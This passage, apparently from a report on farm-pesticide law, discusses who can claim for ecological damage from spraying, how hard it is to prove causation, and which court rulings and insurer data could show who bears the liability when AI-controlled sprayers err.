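The neighbour can sue over the tomatoes, but nobody lost income when the plants in the stream died. An angling club might have a claim if it owned the fishing rights and could prove that the fish declined. Nobody owns the insects that lived on the plants. The AI Act's definition of a safety component also refers only to persons and property, so it can cover livestock but not wild fish.

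Public authorities can act instead. Under the EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004, they can require a business that uses pesticides to repair damage to water or protected species, even if the business was not at fault. Environmental groups can ask an authority to step in. But the damage must be significant, so one contaminated stretch of stream may not qualify. The American "Superfund" law lets public bodies claim for damage to natural resources, but it exempts the application of registered pesticides. Some states, including Iowa, charge polluters for dead fish, though a herbicide may do much of its harm without killing any.

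It is also difficult to prove who caused the harm. A pulse of herbicide can pass down a stream within hours, and the plants may die after tests no longer detect it. If ten farms upstream sprayed that week, each farmer can blame the others. Ten small doses, each harmless alone, could together do the damage even if no farmer made a mistake.

A 2022 Spanish law made the Mar Menor, a lagoon badly polluted by farm fertiliser, a legal person, and anyone may go to court on its behalf. This solves the problem of who can sue for damage to an ecosystem, but whoever sues still has to prove where the pollution came from. A fixed strip along the bank that the sprayer can't treat would protect most streams better than a lawsuit after the damage.

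### Rulings and claims to look for

In the United States, the most useful ruling would come from an appeals court in a case where a machine-learning model's error damaged a neighbour's crop. The court would need to decide whether the error made the machine defective, and whether the applicator's breach of the pesticide label reduced the damages the maker owed. A ruling that only let such a claim proceed would add little to the Garcia decision.

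European courts will have to decide whether the new directive covers a new model on an old sprayer, whether training data is a component, and whether claimants can obtain the machinery logs. The directive requires countries to publish final appeal judgments and the Commission to collect them in a public database. The Commission must report by December 2030 on how the directive is working, including whether companies can get product liability insurance. Because the directive excludes damage to commercial crops, the published judgments may include few ordinary spray-drift cases.

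Insurers could provide evidence sooner by publishing the number of drift claims per million hectares for sprayers that set their own dose and for ordinary ones, matched by crop, region and wind. The comparison would show whether the technology causes more or less damage.

They could also test the crumple-zone argument by tracing who finally paid, after the companies had settled among themselves, in a few hundred settled claims where the logs show a software error. If contractors and their insurers bore most of the cost even when the contractor could not have seen the error, Elish's worry would be justified on farms. If the makers usually repaid them, the law would be working better than it appears to from who is sued first. Settlements are often confidential, so regulators might have to require insurers to report these figures without names.
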